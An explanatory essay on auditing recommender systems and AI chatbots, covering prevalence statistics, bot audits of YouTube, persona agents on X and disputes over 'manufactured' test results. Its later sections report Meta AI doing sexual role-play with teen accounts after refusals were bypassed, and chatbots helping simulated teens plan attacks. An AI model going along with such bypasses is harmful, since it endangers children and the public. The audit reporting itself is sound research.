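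Instagram's slides report that 51.6% of surveyed users had at least one problem in the past week, nearly the same as Bejar's overall figure. But the survey covered 22 problems, including seeing too many ads, losing a password and having the app crash, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people came to harm. It also undercounts people who had any of the 22 problems, because each person answered questions about only five of them.

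Meta's spokesman objected that the survey was worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted sexual advances, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article. Instagram's researchers also first estimated that 24.4% of young teenagers received such advances, then revised the figure to 13%. A correction that large is a reason to be cautious about the other results. Still, if the true figure were half of 13%, about one young teenager in 15 would be receiving unwanted sexual advances every week.

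The spokesman also denied that the surveys and the prevalence figures conflict, and *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* quotes him as saying that Meta acts on both. The arithmetic from the YouTube audit supports him on the narrow point that both sets of figures could be accurate. At 5.5 bullying views per 10,000, someone who sees 700 posts a week has about a 32% chance of seeing at least one that Meta would count as bullying. In Instagram's survey, 31.1% of users aged 22 to 26 said they had seen someone bullied that week. The close match means little, because the 700 is a guess, bullying views surely cluster, and users and reviewers won't always agree on what bullying is, but the calculation still shows that a low rate per view is compatible with a high rate per person.

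Counting views is a good way for Meta to check whether its moderators are reducing people's exposure to content that breaks the rules, but a poor way to answer a parent who asks how likely a 14-year-old is to be harassed this week. Bejar's surveys are better for that, even with their vaguer definitions. He wants regulators to make companies run the surveys continually and publish the results every quarter, broken down by age and by the part of the app where the problem occurred.

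The gap between the two kinds of figure has since come up in American court cases. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a child safety case. Lee, in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, reports that the allegations included a failure to disclose what Meta knew about the prevalence of content on teenage suicide. In August, Meta agreed to pay a group of states up to $17 billion over ten years. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* describes Bejar's testimony that internal studies had shown much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than Meta acknowledged in public. Meta denies the states' allegations, and the case settled before the court ruled on them.

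### How a low rate can mislead

A vivid demonstration can make a rare problem look common. A low base rate can do the opposite, even when the number is correct.

The simplest way to lower the rate without making children safer is to add harmless use. Suppose the pharmacy puts its chatbot on the home page, and people start an extra million conversations a month about opening hours. The rate of unsafe advice falls from one in 8,300 conversations to one in 16,700, but 120 conversations a month still contain unsafe advice.

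A company can also choose a denominator that produces a rate few people want to know. In its 2026 report, Meta states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Even if the total were only 100 billion, 0.1% of it would be 100 million. Someone whose post has disappeared would rather know what share of Meta's removals are mistakes, which requires dividing by the number of removals. If Meta had removed 500 million posts and been wrong about 50 million, one removal in ten would have been a mistake, and the "less than 0.1%" would still be true.

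Rates usually give every event the same weight, however harmful it is. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) instead defined the total impact of harmful content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. It added that views are relatively easy to count, while impact is much harder to measure. View-based prevalence counts only the views. If views of crude insults fall by 1,000 in a month when views of posts teaching teenagers to hide self-harm rise by 100, prevalence falls, although most people would say that things had got worse.

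Averaging over a long period can hide a short failure. Meta described its rate of enforcement mistakes in late 2025 as consistent, apart from a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. If a faulty update made the pharmacy's chatbot give a wrong dose in 20% of its conversations about medicines for two days, the average over the year would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. But a customer who asked about a dose on either day would have had a one-in-five chance of getting a wrong answer.

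## Simulated users against real users: the dispute over YouTube

The puppets in Haroon and colleagues' audit watched whatever YouTube lined up next, 20 videos in a row. Hardly anyone uses YouTube like that, and researchers have argued for years about whether such bots can reveal anything about real viewers. The bots are supposed to support this argument:

1. A bot that obeys YouTube's recommendations reaches extreme videos.
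2. People obey YouTube's recommendations.
3. So YouTube's recommender leads people to extreme videos.

An audit can test the first premise directly, and several audits have given it at least weak support. The dispute is mostly over the second. The argument holds only if people choose videos as the bot does, regardless of what they are about. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) notes that YouTube's chief product officer has said 70% of the videos people watch there come through recommendations, which seems to support the second premise. But people choose from a list of recommendations, and someone who clicks only on cookery videos can follow recommendations all day without watching anything extreme.

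Economists had a similar argument about paired tests for job discrimination. James Heckman, in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), objected that these tests measure how the average employer in a sample treats applicants, while real applicants choose where to apply. Suppose 20 of a city's 100 employers turn away every Black applicant. Testers who pick employers at random will encounter discrimination 20% of the time. If Black job-seekers know which employers discriminate and send them only 5% of their applications, they will encounter discrimination 5% of the time.

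The objection is stronger for YouTube than for employers, because a viewer loses nothing by ignoring a conspiracy video. A job-seeker who has to avoid a fifth of the city's employers is worse off, even if nobody ever turns them away.

### Random walks and comment histories

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked at both simulated and real users. It sorted 349 channels into ordinary media and three political communities. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects. The "Alt-lite" came next, whose members flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them. The most extreme was the openly racist "Alt-right".

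To simulate users, the researchers collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and mapped which channels led to which. A program then took thousands of five-step random walks across the map. At each step, it was more likely to move to a channel that YouTube recommended often.

YouTube recommended both channels and individual videos at the time. From an Alt-lite starting point, the program came across an Alt-right channel in about one walk in 25 when it followed channel recommendations, and about one in 2,000 when it followed video recommendations. Even the lower figure may be too high, because more than three-quarters of the video recommendations pointed to channels outside the study, and the researchers did not let the program follow those recommendations.

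Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gathered all these recommendations without personalisation, so the walks don't show what YouTube recommended to any particular user. They declined to make bold claims about the algorithm for this reason, and because they had seen only a tiny fraction of its recommendations.

Their evidence about real people came from 72 million comments. Of the users who commented lightly on Alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had started out commenting only on Alt-lite channels and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. So some people did move towards more extreme channels. But a comment doesn't show how its writer found the video. Hosts from these communities also interviewed and debated one another, and a viewer could have followed a guest from one channel to the next without the recommender. The percentages also cover only people who had already reached Alt-right channels,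 so they don't measure what share of Alt-lite viewers ever moved on.

### What panels of real viewers did

To find out how people reach far-right videos, researchers turned to panels, groups of volunteers who let a company or research team record their browsing. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the market research company Nielsen's records of 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on a desktop computer between 2016 and 2019. They reasoned that if recommendations were drawing people to far-right videos, viewers should mostly reach them from other YouTube videos and watch more of them as a session went on.

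Viewers reached 36% of far-right videos from another YouTube video and 41% from an outside website. Far-right videos were no more common later in a session or in longer sessions. About 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, so most sessions could not have included a chain of recommendations. People who mostly watched far-right political channels were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites.

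The 36% is sizable, and it leaves out YouTube's homepage, which is also filled with recommendations. Another 8% of far-right views began there, bringing the total to 44%. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not always tell which video had led to which when someone had several tabs open. However, the same two routes accounted for 51% of views of mainstream left-wing channels. Recommendations clearly brought people to far-right videos, but at least as often to other political videos.

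More seriously, Nielsen's records show what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them, so a panellist who turned down a hundred far-right recommendations looks the same as one who never received any.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, filled this gap with a browser extension that saved recommendations as well as clicks. It recorded 1,181 Americans for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. Most of the viewing of "alternative" and extremist channels came from a small group, many of them subscribers, who had expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment in surveys. Among people who did not subscribe to any such channel, only 3% watched a video from one because YouTube had recommended it.

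If that 3% figure held for all of YouTube's more than 250 million American users, it would mean about 7.5 million people in under five months. But the "alternative" category included Joe Rogan, whose podcast drew 11.8% of all visits to alternative channels, so some of the 3% may have watched only innocuous videos, such as celebrity interviews. Chen and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the number of people whom recommendations drew in.

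Chen and colleagues also suggest that YouTube may have fixed the problem before their study. The company changed its recommender in 2019 and later said that people were spending 50% less time on "borderline" videos that it had recommended. Chen and colleagues add that the most susceptible people may already have been radicalised by then. However, most of the Nielsen panel's four years fall before or during the change, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues still found no drift towards the far right within sessions. This makes it less likely that a powerful effect existed and then disappeared in 2019, although an effect on a few individuals would hardly show in population averages.

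### The amplification paradox

Bots that followed YouTube's recommendations found increasingly extreme videos, while people who used the site mostly did not. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) calls this the amplification paradox. Amplification means that a recommender causes people to consume more of something than they would have chosen without it. The paper builds a small model of a video site to show that one recommender can produce both findings.

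The site has 600 users, whom the researchers lined up from left to right, and 600 videos in five topics: far left, left, centre, right and far right. A table called the utility matrix gives a number for how much each user values each video. Centrist videos have some value for many users. Far-right videos have a high value for the few users at one end of the line and almost none for the rest.

The recommender cannot see this table and has no information about politics. It has only a record of who watched what. To serve a user, it finds the ten other users whose histories are most similar and gives every unwatched video a score:

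score = sum of (similarity × watched) ÷ sum of similarities

Here "watched" is 1 if the similar user has seen the video and 0 if not. If there were only three similar users, with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a video watched by the first and third would score 0.7. The recommender then offers the user 20 videos.

The researchers let users choose from the 20 videos either at random, with every video equally likely, as a bot with no preferences would, or by preference, with each video's chance proportional to its value for that user. Suppose a centrist's list contains three far-right videos worth 1 each and 17 others worth 10 each. The chance of picking a far-right video is 15% under random choice and 3 in 173, or 1.7%, under preference-based choice.

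Before measuring anything, the researchers had every user choose by preference for about 60 rounds, so that the recommender had histories to learn from. They then picked a user, replaced that user's history with a single video and followed what happened next.

When users chose at random, recommendations drifted towards both extremes wherever the user started. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose over 20 steps from about 13%, roughly what random selection would give, to about 17%. Far-right videos make up 75 of the 600 on the site, or 12.5%. When users chose by preference, those who started in the centre rarely received or picked far-right videos. Even the users who liked far-right videos most did not watch more of them than the researchers' baseline predicted.

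Whether a recommender amplifies something depends on what we compare it with. The researchers compared it with a world in which each user picks from all 600 videos in proportion to their value to that user. If far-right videos carry 40% of the total value for some user, that user would watch 40% far-right videos, and anything less counts as "deamplification". But nobody can look through all of YouTube. Without a recommender, that user would depend on search, friends and links from other websites, and far-right videos might make up far less than 40% of what they found. Compared with that, the same recommender could count as an amplifier.

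Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West liken their paper to an existence proof. Using one set of numbers that they consider reasonable, they showed that the bot audits and the panel studies can both be right. They did not show that YouTube works this way. Their model also keeps every user's tastes fixed, so it can't represent what critics of YouTube fear most, that watching changes what people want to watch.

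Still, the model usefully predicts that the drift has nothing to do with politics and that a bot should drift towards any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry, the researchers' example. A later experiment on the real YouTube fits this prediction. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) had bots follow chains of recommendations ten videos deep. The recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first level and 6.0 million at the tenth. An auditor who sees a bot arrive at obscure conspiracy videos should therefore check whether it would have arrived at obscure carpentry videos just as fast.

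### Counterfactual bots

Researchers can't establish what YouTube's recommender does from a model, or from bots or a panel of real users alone. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined bots with panel data in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. A counterfactual bot first copies a real person's viewing history and then follows a fixed rule, so researchers can compare its path with the one the person took.

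The histories came from a newer Nielsen panel of 87,988 Americans and were recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers chose 125 "focal users", each with a run of 120 videos. Of these users, 32 watched centrist channels and 93 watched various amounts of far-right material. Such far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the total, so the researchers deliberately oversampled them.

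For each focal user, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose their next 60 from YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule. The researchers scored every video by its channel's political leaning, with zero for the centre and higher numbers for the right, and subtracted each rule-following bot's score from the real person's. A positive gap means that the person chose more right-wing videos than the recommender alone would have supplied.

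| Rule for the last 60 videos | Baseline gap | Gap in standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top video in the sidebar ("up next") | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Take a random video from the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Take a random video from the homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

The gaps in the table are starting points from a statistical model, and they grow with the person's preference for far-right videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the "up next" gap by about 0.003, so thirty would add 0.09, more than one standard deviation. For centrist users, the bots and the people watched similar videos. The gap did not change as the bots went deeper, so there was no sign of a drift towards more extreme videos.

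In the earlier panel, people who watched four far-right videos in one session went on to watch about 31 seconds more of them per day than similar people did. Either they had become more interested, or YouTube had reacted to the burst by offering more. In the experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, people who had just had such a burst mostly went on to more partisan videos than the bots that had copied them, which suggests that a change of interest explains the increase better than YouTube's reaction does.

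They also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but the homepage still showed a few after 90.

For heavy viewers of far-right videos, then, the original argument seems backwards. On average, following YouTube's recommendations would have shown them less extreme videos than the ones they chose. These bots also cast some doubt on the first premise. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that earlier bots had trained on a higher concentration of extreme videos than any real person watches, which may be one reason those bots found more such videos.

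### Objections to the counterfactual bots

An average can hide harm to a few people. Suppose a recommender causes 95 people to watch two fewer far-right videos a week and five people to watch 20 more. The average falls by nearly one video per person, so it would be accurate to report a moderating effect on average, even though five people now watch many more far-right videos. The statistical model behind the table accounts for only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so the effect could vary widely between people and between videos. The researchers report results separately for light, medium and heavy viewers of the far right, but they cannot do so for people who are about to start watching, because nobody knows who they are.

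A second difficulty is that the real people were also using YouTube's recommendations. The experiment compares people who rely on them partly with bots that rely on them completely, and includes no one who goes without them. A viewer might, for example, pick the one far-right video out of every list of 20 recommendations. That viewer would watch only far-right videos, all recommended by YouTube, while about 5% of the videos watched by a bot picking at random from similar lists would be far-right. The experiment would attribute the whole difference to the viewer's preferences, although the viewer might have found few of the videos without the lists. The bots therefore provide good evidence that YouTube does not push a passive viewer to the right, but weaker evidence about how much it helps an eager viewer find far-right videos.

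The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, because the earlier version can no longer be tested. The panel covered only desktop computers, though in the earlier Nielsen data about twice as many people visited YouTube on a phone each month as on a desktop. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded.

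Perhaps the most important objection is that YouTube may change people's tastes over years. Someone who watched it every evening from 2015 to 2021 may have picked up some of their preferences there. If so, the bot copied preferences that YouTube had helped to create, and the experiment attributed them to the viewer alone.

Longer studies of real people could help, though they are hard to interpret. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) uses two surveys and the year of YouTube viewing between them to compare 52 people whose views became more extreme with 286 whose views stayed the same. The first group watched more videos about gaming, science and technology, and vehicles, while the second watched more comedy, music and films. This difference may reflect the sort of person whose views were going to change anyway. With only 52 people in the first group,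 it would also be hard to separate the effect of viewing from that of age, sex or friends.

An experiment avoids this problem, because researchers decide at random who sees what. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and gave some people more one-sided recommendations than others. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's political attitudes.

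Even if a recommender leads people to extreme videos, the videos may not change their minds. These experiments test that step, which the three-line argument leaves out. The result is good evidence against a quick and powerful effect, but a slow effect could need months, and participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), warns that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. If one person in 500 reacted strongly, the averages would barely change.

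### What obedient bots can still show

The older bot audits are still useful. They show that YouTube offered certain videos to accounts with certain histories, and no panel study contradicts that. If YouTube announced that it had stopped recommending a conspiracy theory, a single bot that still received such a recommendation could disprove the claim.

Bots are also good for comparisons, such as the earlier test of YouTube's "Not interested" button. They can show whether a new policy had any effect, or how long the homepage keeps recommending videos based on an old interest, which matters to someone trying to stop watching far-right videos or diet videos.

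Some viewers, such as toddlers with tablets and people who have fallen asleep with autoplay on, may also come close to accepting whatever YouTube plays next. An auditor could defend the second premise much more easily for them than for adults in general. The auditor would have to state that the audit is about these viewers, train the bots on what toddlers watch, and find out how often parents leave autoplay running.

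These bots can't show how common rabbit holes are among all users. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West conclude that audits are of limited use for measuring this unless they model how people choose what to watch.

### How the settings change the result

An audit's results depend on dozens of small decisions, even if they are read only as a description of what a bot receives. Chandio and colleagues tested some of these decisions by running pairs of YouTube bots that differed in one setting. They trained each bot on 32 videos, either popular ones or obscure ones from fringe forums, then showed it a final "seed" video before collecting recommendations. Changing the seed video usually altered the recommendations more than changing all 32 training videos did. An auditor who uses a conspiracy video as the seed may therefore be measuring the effect of that video more than the effect of the account's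 history.

Other settings did not seem to matter. Bots that watched 10% of each video got much the same recommendations as bots that watched more, and bots with accounts got much the same as bots that only kept YouTube's cookies in their browsers. Using the simpler settings would save auditors a good deal of money, but the evidence is thin. Each comparison used only eight sets of recommendations, four for each setting, and the uncertainty ranges often spanned several million views. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about accounts. In their tests, recommendations matched viewing history differently for logged-out bots than for logged-in ones, so they used logged-in accounts throughout. Until this is settled, it is safer to use bots with accounts when studying people who have them.

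A bot with a fresh browser also lacks the history of reading news, shopping and searching for symptoms that real users build up outside YouTube. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* points out that Google can track people across the web, and that earlier political audits of YouTube ignored this. If visits to other sites affect recommendations, the bot is less like a real user than its carefully chosen viewing history suggests.

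On social networks, auditors must also decide how many accounts a bot follows and how far it scrolls. *Auditing the audits* examines both choices in a simulation of Twitter (now X). The simulation used real accounts' follow lists and predicted which tweets their owners would like or retweet. The paper compares a feed ranked by predicted engagement with one that shows the newest tweets first.

With a realistic spread of follow lists, the typical tweet was 47 minutes old in the newest-first feed and 4.5 hours old in the ranked feed, nearly six times as old. For accounts that followed only 10 to 100 others, the figures were 2.8 and 4.8 hours, a ratio of 1.7. So a bot that follows too few accounts can make a ranking algorithm's effect look much weaker than it is, because the algorithm has fewer tweets to choose from. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for this bias, but the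 paper's figures and discussion support this reading. Earlier audits had used bots that followed fewer than 60 accounts, while three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150.

Short sessions had the opposite effect. On one measure, the variety of authors in the ranked feed was 40% lower than in the newest-first feed over the first ten tweets, but 30% lower over sessions of realistic length. A careless auditor could therefore make two errors that partly cancel out, without being able to tell.

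### Repeating an audit three years later

If so much depends on the settings, other researchers ought to repeat audits before anyone relies on them. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat several earlier studies of TikTok. One study's published code was missing important parts, and another's was no longer online. TikTok had changed its pages, added many more advertisements and become better at catching bots. It banned five of the team's bots during the audit and 15 afterwards.

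The results had changed as well. In an audit published in 2022, two bots that behaved identically saw feeds that were 35% similar, and in early 2025 the similarity was 10%. The older studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer now had the most influence.

TikTok may have rewritten its algorithm, but it may also never have registered that the bots were following anyone. The team then used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records on the bots. The viewing histories were almost perfect, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same thing happened to ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. If TikTok did not register the follows, the audit could not measure how much following matters. Other auditors should make the same check, since a bot's own log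 records only what the bot tried to do.

The results also depended on the measure. When the team measured the share of hashtags two videos had in common, the feeds of bots in the same country were about ten times as similar as those of bots in different countries. When a single matching hashtag was enough, similarity was 80–90% within the United States and still about 65% between countries. An auditor could use these results to report either that location transforms the feed or that it makes a moderate difference.

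Repeating an audit within a few weeks is a much easier test. Mosnar and colleagues ran some of their scenarios twice and found no significant differences, which suggests that their findings were stable in the short term, though perhaps not for longer. Auditors therefore need to date their sock-puppet results, just as they need to give the period that a prevalence figure covers.

### AI agents as simulated users

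When an audit's bots don't choose like people, the obvious remedy is to build more realistic ones. Morosini and colleagues ran language-model personas on X, which partly meets the demand that audits should model users' preferences.

In their audit, a classifier labelled 3.9% of posts in the newest-first feed as toxic. Such posts were 39% more common in X's algorithmic feed, making up about 5.4% of it. For left-leaning personas, the algorithmic feed contained 80% more toxic posts, while for right-leaning personas there was no clear change. This illustrates the concern that averages in the YouTube studies could hide large differences between users.

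The researchers also changed an account's displayed age, gender or location while keeping its persona the same. Across all personas, these changes had almost no consistent effect. Within single personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and the effects ran in different directions. The team treats the individual results as exploratory, but reporting only the overall average would have hidden this pattern.

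Morosini and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need the agents to be faithful copies of people. This is mostly right for the comparisons between displayed ages or genders, because both accounts have the same persona and any oddity in the model's behaviour should largely cancel out. It is less true of the toxicity figures, because the recommender learns from what an account does, so an agent's strange habits will skew its recommendations.

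The agents probably gave X's algorithm far more engagement data than an ordinary user does. The researchers instructed the model to engage actively, such as by liking a post, following its author or reading the replies, at least once in every five posts. The volunteers whose data went into *Auditing the audits* liked about one tweet in 180 and retweeted about one in 800. The comparison is rough because nobody recorded how often the volunteers read replies.

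*PersonaAct* (2026) describes a similar agent, tested on the Chinese video platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. The agent let each platform adapt to one persona, then switched to the opposite persona. How easily it escaped its old recommendations depended on both the platform and the persona. The test resembles the forgetting experiment on YouTube, except that the choices came from a model instead of a recorded history.

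Auditors should check agents against people before using them to estimate how often something happens to people, because an agent whose persona has the right age and politics can still click on the wrong things. Chen and colleagues' browser extension saved both the recommendations shown on screen and the videos each person went on to watch. With data like that, an auditor could give an agent a person's background, show it the same recommendations, and compare how often the agent and the person pick a far-right video. If the agent picks one twice as often, any rate it produces on the live site will probably be too high.

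## When the audited company says the result was manufactured

In early 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters posing as users of various ages held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots. *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that Meta AI, the company's main chatbot, took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the user began by giving their age and school year. A Meta spokesman replied that this use of the product was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". He added that Meta had nevertheless made it harder for anyone else who wanted to spend hours manipulating its products.

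This reply contains four objections. "Hypothetical" suggests that the situation never arises in real use, and "fringe" that it arises but is rare. Calling the result "manufactured" blames the testers, and mentioning the new measures implies that the result is out of date. Companies often combine these objections, as OpenAI did when The New York Times showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles. But each objection needs its own evidence, and some undermine others. A situation that arises rarely isn't hypothetical, and few companies bother to fix a fault that they think nobody will encounter.

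### What each objection has to prove

| Objection | What would prove it | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| The condition could not arise in real use | Evidence that the public product stops real users from doing what the tester did, for example because the tester used a developers' setting | The risk from people who do have that access |
| It could arise, but it is rare | A count from real use, with a stated unit, population and period, that includes similar cases as well as the exact one tested | The existence claim, and the harm to the few people affected |
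| The tester caused the output | A full record showing that the tester supplied the harmful content, or that well-protected systems respond to the same inputs in the same way | The fact that the system went along with it |
| The system has since changed | A repeat of the test on the current version, with new variations as well as the old inputs | The finding about the old version, and any harm it did while people were using it |

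Meta's claim that the problem was hypothetical is weak. The reporters used ordinary accounts on the public product, so anyone could have done what they did. The claim is also weak if Meta meant that no real 13-year-old would do the same, because Meta said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses (one in 5,000) its chatbots gave to under-18s over 30 days, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025). Those responses went to real teenagers, though some may have been much milder than what the Journal found.

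The 0.02% figure is better evidence that the problem was rare. It comes from real use and specifies a unit, a population and a period, which is more than most companies provide. The number of teenagers affected is still unclear. If responses with sexual content were spread evenly, a teenager who received 200 responses that month would have had about a 4% chance of getting at least one. But these responses may have been concentrated among some users, as the problematic recommendations in the YouTube audit were.

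The Journal found that Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but that reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene. Meta's own staff had needed even less effort, which is hard to describe as hours of manipulation. One employee wrote in an internal note that red-teamers had got inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even after telling the chatbot they were 13.

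Meta did change its products so that accounts registered to minors could no longer have sexual role-play with Meta AI. But when the Journal ran more tests shortly before publication, Meta AI often still engaged in the role-play with a user who said they were underage. The fix seems to have relied on the age given at registration, so it would have done little to protect a child who had lied about their age.

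### Advertisements beside extremist posts on X

Media Matters for America, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, published a report about X in November 2023. It included screenshots of advertisements for Apple, Bravo, IBM, Oracle and Xfinity beside posts praising Hitler and the Nazi party. IBM, Comcast (which owns Xfinity) and several other companies then pulled their advertising, and X sued Media Matters four days after the report, as Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X sues Media Matters for defamation* (2023) describes.

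X does not deny that its site displayed these pairings. X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Media Matters went to great lengths to produce them. X says that Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old because X filters the advertisements that newer accounts see. The account followed only 30 others, compared with 219 for a typical active user, and all 30 were either known for extreme content or belonged to large advertisers. X says Media Matters then scrolled and refreshed until the account was receiving 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as a typical user.

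Media Matters offered examples involving five brands, and X responded with rates. X says that only one of its more than 500 million monthly users, Media Matters itself, saw the IBM, Comcast and Oracle advertisements beside the posts in question. It says that two users saw Apple's, at least one of which was Media Matters, and that the pairings made up 0.0000009090909% of that day's impressions, or about one in 110 million.

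This is good evidence that those particular pairings were rare, assuming X counted correctly. But an advertiser would want to know how often its advertisements appear beside any extremist post, including the thousands that Media Matters did not screenshot. X gives another figure that comes closer to this, saying that 99% of its measured advertisements in 2023 appeared next to content above the "brand safety floor", a minimum standard set by an advertising industry group. The remaining 1% or so is roughly a million times the share X gives for the pairings in the report. The two figures don't conflict, because the 1% covers many kinds of unsuitable content, but the smaller one is a poor guide to an advertiser's overall risk.

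X treats the refreshing and the choice of accounts as one trick, but they affect the result differently. Refreshing mostly adds attempts. If X places advertisements in the same way however fast someone scrolls, an hour on the Media Matters account was like 15 hours on a typical one, and a user with the same feed could have seen the same pairings by scrolling for longer. The choice of 30 accounts, all extremists or big brands, changes the chance of a bad pairing on each attempt, so it is a much better reason than the refreshing to doubt that the result applies to typical users.

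X also argues that Media Matters, not X, was responsible for the placements. Media Matters chose which accounts to follow and how long to keep scrolling, but X's software determined which advertisement appeared beside which post. X says its default protections are designed to keep advertisements away from content that breaks its rules. Media Matters' president, Angelo Carusone, told Reuters that the findings contradicted X's statements about its protections. If the posts broke X's rules, the screenshots show that the protections could fail for an account with this kind of feed.

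X could have tested its argument with its own logs. Many real people follow extremist accounts, and X could have counted how often big brands' advertisements appeared beside extremist posts in those people's feeds. If that almost never happened, the Media Matters account's unusual behaviour would be the likely explanation for its result. If it happened every day, Media Matters had found a real problem, even though its method was artificial. The viewer counts in the complaint cover only the posts in the report, so we can't tell from them which was the case.

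X's complaint is most persuasive on what Media Matters told its readers. X alleges that the report did not mention the 30 accounts or the refreshing, that the screenshots left out the surrounding posts, and that the account was private, so nobody could see whom it followed. The headline said that X "has been placing" the advertisements beside pro-Nazi content, which many readers would take to mean that it did so regularly. A short description of the account would have let advertisers judge for themselves. IBM, which called the situation "entirely unacceptable", might have left anyway, because a company that fears being pictured beside a swastika has reason to worry about even one screenshot.

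Media Matters later sued X, and its *Complaint* (2025) says that the reporting was truthful and that X's lawsuits were punishment for it. A federal judge in Texas let X's original case go ahead in 2024, a decision that Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) attacks. An appeals court told the judge to reconsider moving the case to California, but he again refused to move it in September 2025, as Koenig (2025) reports in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*. In April 2026 the two sides were still fighting over documents. The court ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process, as Brewer (2026) reports in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*.

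X has also sued in Ireland and Singapore. An American appeals court allowed those cases to continue in December 2025, and Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the fight, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Two government investigations also followed the report, and judges blocked both, at least for a time. Texas's attorney general had demanded records to find out whether Media Matters "fraudulently manipulated data", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Media Matters v. Paxton*. The Federal Trade Commission opened the other investigation, and the judge found that its motive was retaliatory, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). An auditor who can't afford a long lawsuit may decide not to publish, even if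 the findings are sound.

### Ten chatbots and a pretend attacker

In March 2026, CCDH and CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys took each chatbot through 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios covered crimes such as school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the researchers modelled them on real attacks in the United States and Europe.

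According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*, the pretend boys moved gradually from grievance and distress to questions about planning. CCDH then scored whether the chatbot gave practical help and whether it encouraged or discouraged violence. Overall, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), show that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their tests. The "eight in ten" in many headlines is therefore a share of chatbots, not of conversations or users.

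| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused to assist most of the time |
| Claude | Refused to assist most of the time, and discouraged violence in 76% |

OpenAI called the test "flawed and misleading", which could mean any of the four objections or the separate complaint that CCDH scored the answers wrongly. The scoring is reasonable to question because some of the help was ordinary public information, such as a campus map, which a chatbot should give to nearly everyone who asks. CCDH counted the map as harmful because of what the user had already said, so checking the score requires reading the whole conversation.

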